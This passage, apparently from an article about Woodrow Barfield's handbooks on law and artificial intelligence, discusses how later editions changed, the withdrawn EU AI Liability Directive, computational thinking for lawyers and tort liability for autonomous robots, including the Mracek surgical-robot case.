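The editors moved criminal law out of the part on fundamental rights, and competition and company law from "applications" to a part on business. They added chapters on auditing generative AI, on the EU's AI Act and on whether developers may use copyrighted works under the American fair use doctrine. In 2018 several authors had considered what an AI system might be entitled to, but by 2025 far more of the book concerned the duties of the people and companies that build or use one.

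The second edition has no part on fundamental rights, but its publisher's description, which the College of Europe's library reproduces, includes threats to those rights among the contributors' main concerns. The subject is probably now covered in chapters on other topics, such as bias and automated law enforcement.

A handbook on a fast-changing subject can be out of date by the time it is published. In chapter 24, Ronald Loui proposes additions to the EU's AI Liability Directive, including mandatory insurance. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people to sue when an AI system harmed them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

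In February 2025, four months before the second edition came out, the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Loui's chapter thus discusses additions to a law the EU never adopted, though the case for insurance does not depend on the directive and another legislature could still act on it. The EU had meanwhile revised a different law, the Product Liability Directive, to cover software. The revised rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

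### Computational thinking for lawyers

Barfield's own chapter, *A computational thinking approach for law and artificial intelligence*, opens the second edition. Computational thinking means breaking a problem into steps precise enough for a computer to carry out, which usually involves ignoring irrelevant detail and specifying what information each step needs. The approach is familiar to engineers, and opening the book with it suggests that Barfield wanted lawyers to learn from how programmers work as well as regulate what they produce.

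A rule might require a company to compensate anyone injured by its defective product. Someone who approached it computationally would ask in turn whether the thing is a product, whether it was defective, whether the claimant was injured and whether the defect caused the injury. For a kettle, each question usually has a clear answer. For a robot that has learned from its surroundings since leaving the factory, this method shows that the second question is much harder but doesn't resolve it. The question is hard because the robot may have worked exactly as its designers intended and still done something dangerous.

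Many legal rules are deliberately imprecise. A duty to take "reasonable care" lets a judge consider circumstances that no legislator anticipated, and a programmer who fixed its meaning in advance would remove that flexibility. This is a good reason not to automate every legal decision, but lawyers can break a rule into steps and leave some of them to human judgement. Public agencies already face this problem in practice. In the 2021 handbook, the Norwegian legal scholar Dag Wiese Schartum examined how officials turn legal sources into programs that decide individual cases.

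### Who pays when a robot injures someone

Tort law decides when someone who causes harm must compensate the person harmed. Barfield considered how it applies to robots that act without human supervision in *Liability for autonomous and artificially intelligent robots*, a 2018 article in the robotics journal *Paladyn*. In 2006 his answer for avatars had been that the owner pays for the harm they cause. That rule is simple, but it may seem unfair to an owner who followed the instructions and could not have prevented the accident.

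An injured person in the United States usually has two ways to sue. In a negligence claim, the person must show that somebody's failure to take reasonable care caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In a strict products liability claim, the person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that anyone was careless.

Curtis Karnow, a judge of the California Superior Court in San Francisco, argued in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013) that traditional tort law probably could not make companies liable for the autonomous robots they sell or use. His argument depends on foreseeability, since a company may be unable to predict what such a robot will do. Karnow defined autonomy strictly enough to exclude the drones of the time, including armed ones. He also speculated that traditional tort law might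 eventually apply to robots, and that its tests would change in the process.

Karnow's paper was among those at We Robot, a Stanford conference in April 2013, according to Josh Blackman's blog post *The Threat To Robo-Cars* (2013). The Lifeboat Foundation links to a recording of Karnow and Barfield discussing a paper with almost the same title, probably the same paper. Karnow later wrote the foreword to the 2018 handbook and a chapter for the one on algorithms.

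The argument from foreseeability may be weaker than it seems. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A company that sends a learning robot along a crowded pavement can foresee that it may knock somebody over, even if nobody can say when or why. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, likewise disputed the common view that robots pose formidable problems for negligence law. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window.

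The inference is not always available, as in a case about a surgical robot. Beglinger (2019) describes how a da Vinci robot, which a surgeon operates from a console, stopped working during an operation. The team repositioned its arms, disconnected it and restarted it, but it still didn't work, so the surgeon finished the operation without it. The patient, Roland Mracek, suffered lasting injuries and sued the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical.

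Mracek relied partly on the malfunction theory of products liability, which allows a jury to infer a defect from circumstantial evidence. He did not have to identify the faulty component, but he had to show that the robot had malfunctioned, that nobody had used it abnormally and that there was no other reasonable explanation for the malfunction. The federal courts rejected his claim in 2009 and on appeal in 2010. He had not ruled out other causes, and he had no expert evidence to connect the malfunction with his injuries.

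This robot was not autonomous, so Karnow's problem did not arise, but Mracek still lost for lack of proof. A learning robot could make proof harder, because it might behave differently when investigators tried to reproduce the accident. It might also record everything it sensed and did, which would make proof easier, but only if the injured person could get the recordings from the manufacturer. The EU's abandoned directive would have helped injured people get them.

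In the foreword to Barfield's 2021 handbook, Lord Hodge, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, doubted that products liability would suit most cases, because a "thinking algorithm" could cause damage through its own analysis of data without being defective. He suggested that governments consider compulsory insurance, compensation without proof of fault, or even separate legal personality for programs with specific purposes. He also warned that strict liability might be too demanding, especially in finance, where losses could be too large for insurers to cover.

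In the 2024 handbook, Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi, Daniel Pi and Levi Seidel discuss a rule of "manufacturer residual liability". Operators and victims remain responsible for their own carelessness, and the manufacturer pays for accidents in which neither was careless. This gives the manufacturer a reason to make its robots safer even when nobody could prove a defect. The rule seems better suited to robots that learn than trying to find a faulty part, though the cost would presumably raise prices and could delay some useful machines.

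### Current roles

Barfield's current posts are mostly at academic journals. The publisher's page for the 2025 handbook describes him as an editor of *Virtual Reality* and a review editor for *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, a role that mainly involves assessing submissions. An undated Cambridge University Press biography calls him an associate editor of *Virtual Reality* and also lists him on the editorial board of *Delphi: Interdisciplinary Review of Emerging Technologies*.

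These descriptions come from book publishers, which often rely on what an author tells them, and not from the journals' own lists of editors. The first two posts are probably current, since the 2025 page names both. The third is less certain because the 2021 handbook lists it but the 2025 page does not. The 2024 handbook mentions four editorial boards, two in law and technology and two in virtual reality, but does not name the journals.

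Biographies of Barfield also differ on his professorships. The one beneath his 2024 blog post calls him a former "full professor of engineering and law". The handbook that the post accompanies describes him as a full professor of engineering and a visiting professor of law and technology. Its longer note on contributors says that he taught as a professor of engineering at the University of Washington and Duke University, and more recently lectured on AI and robotics as visiting faculty, but it doesn't name a law school. The blog biography probably conflates his full professorship in engineering with his visiting position in law.
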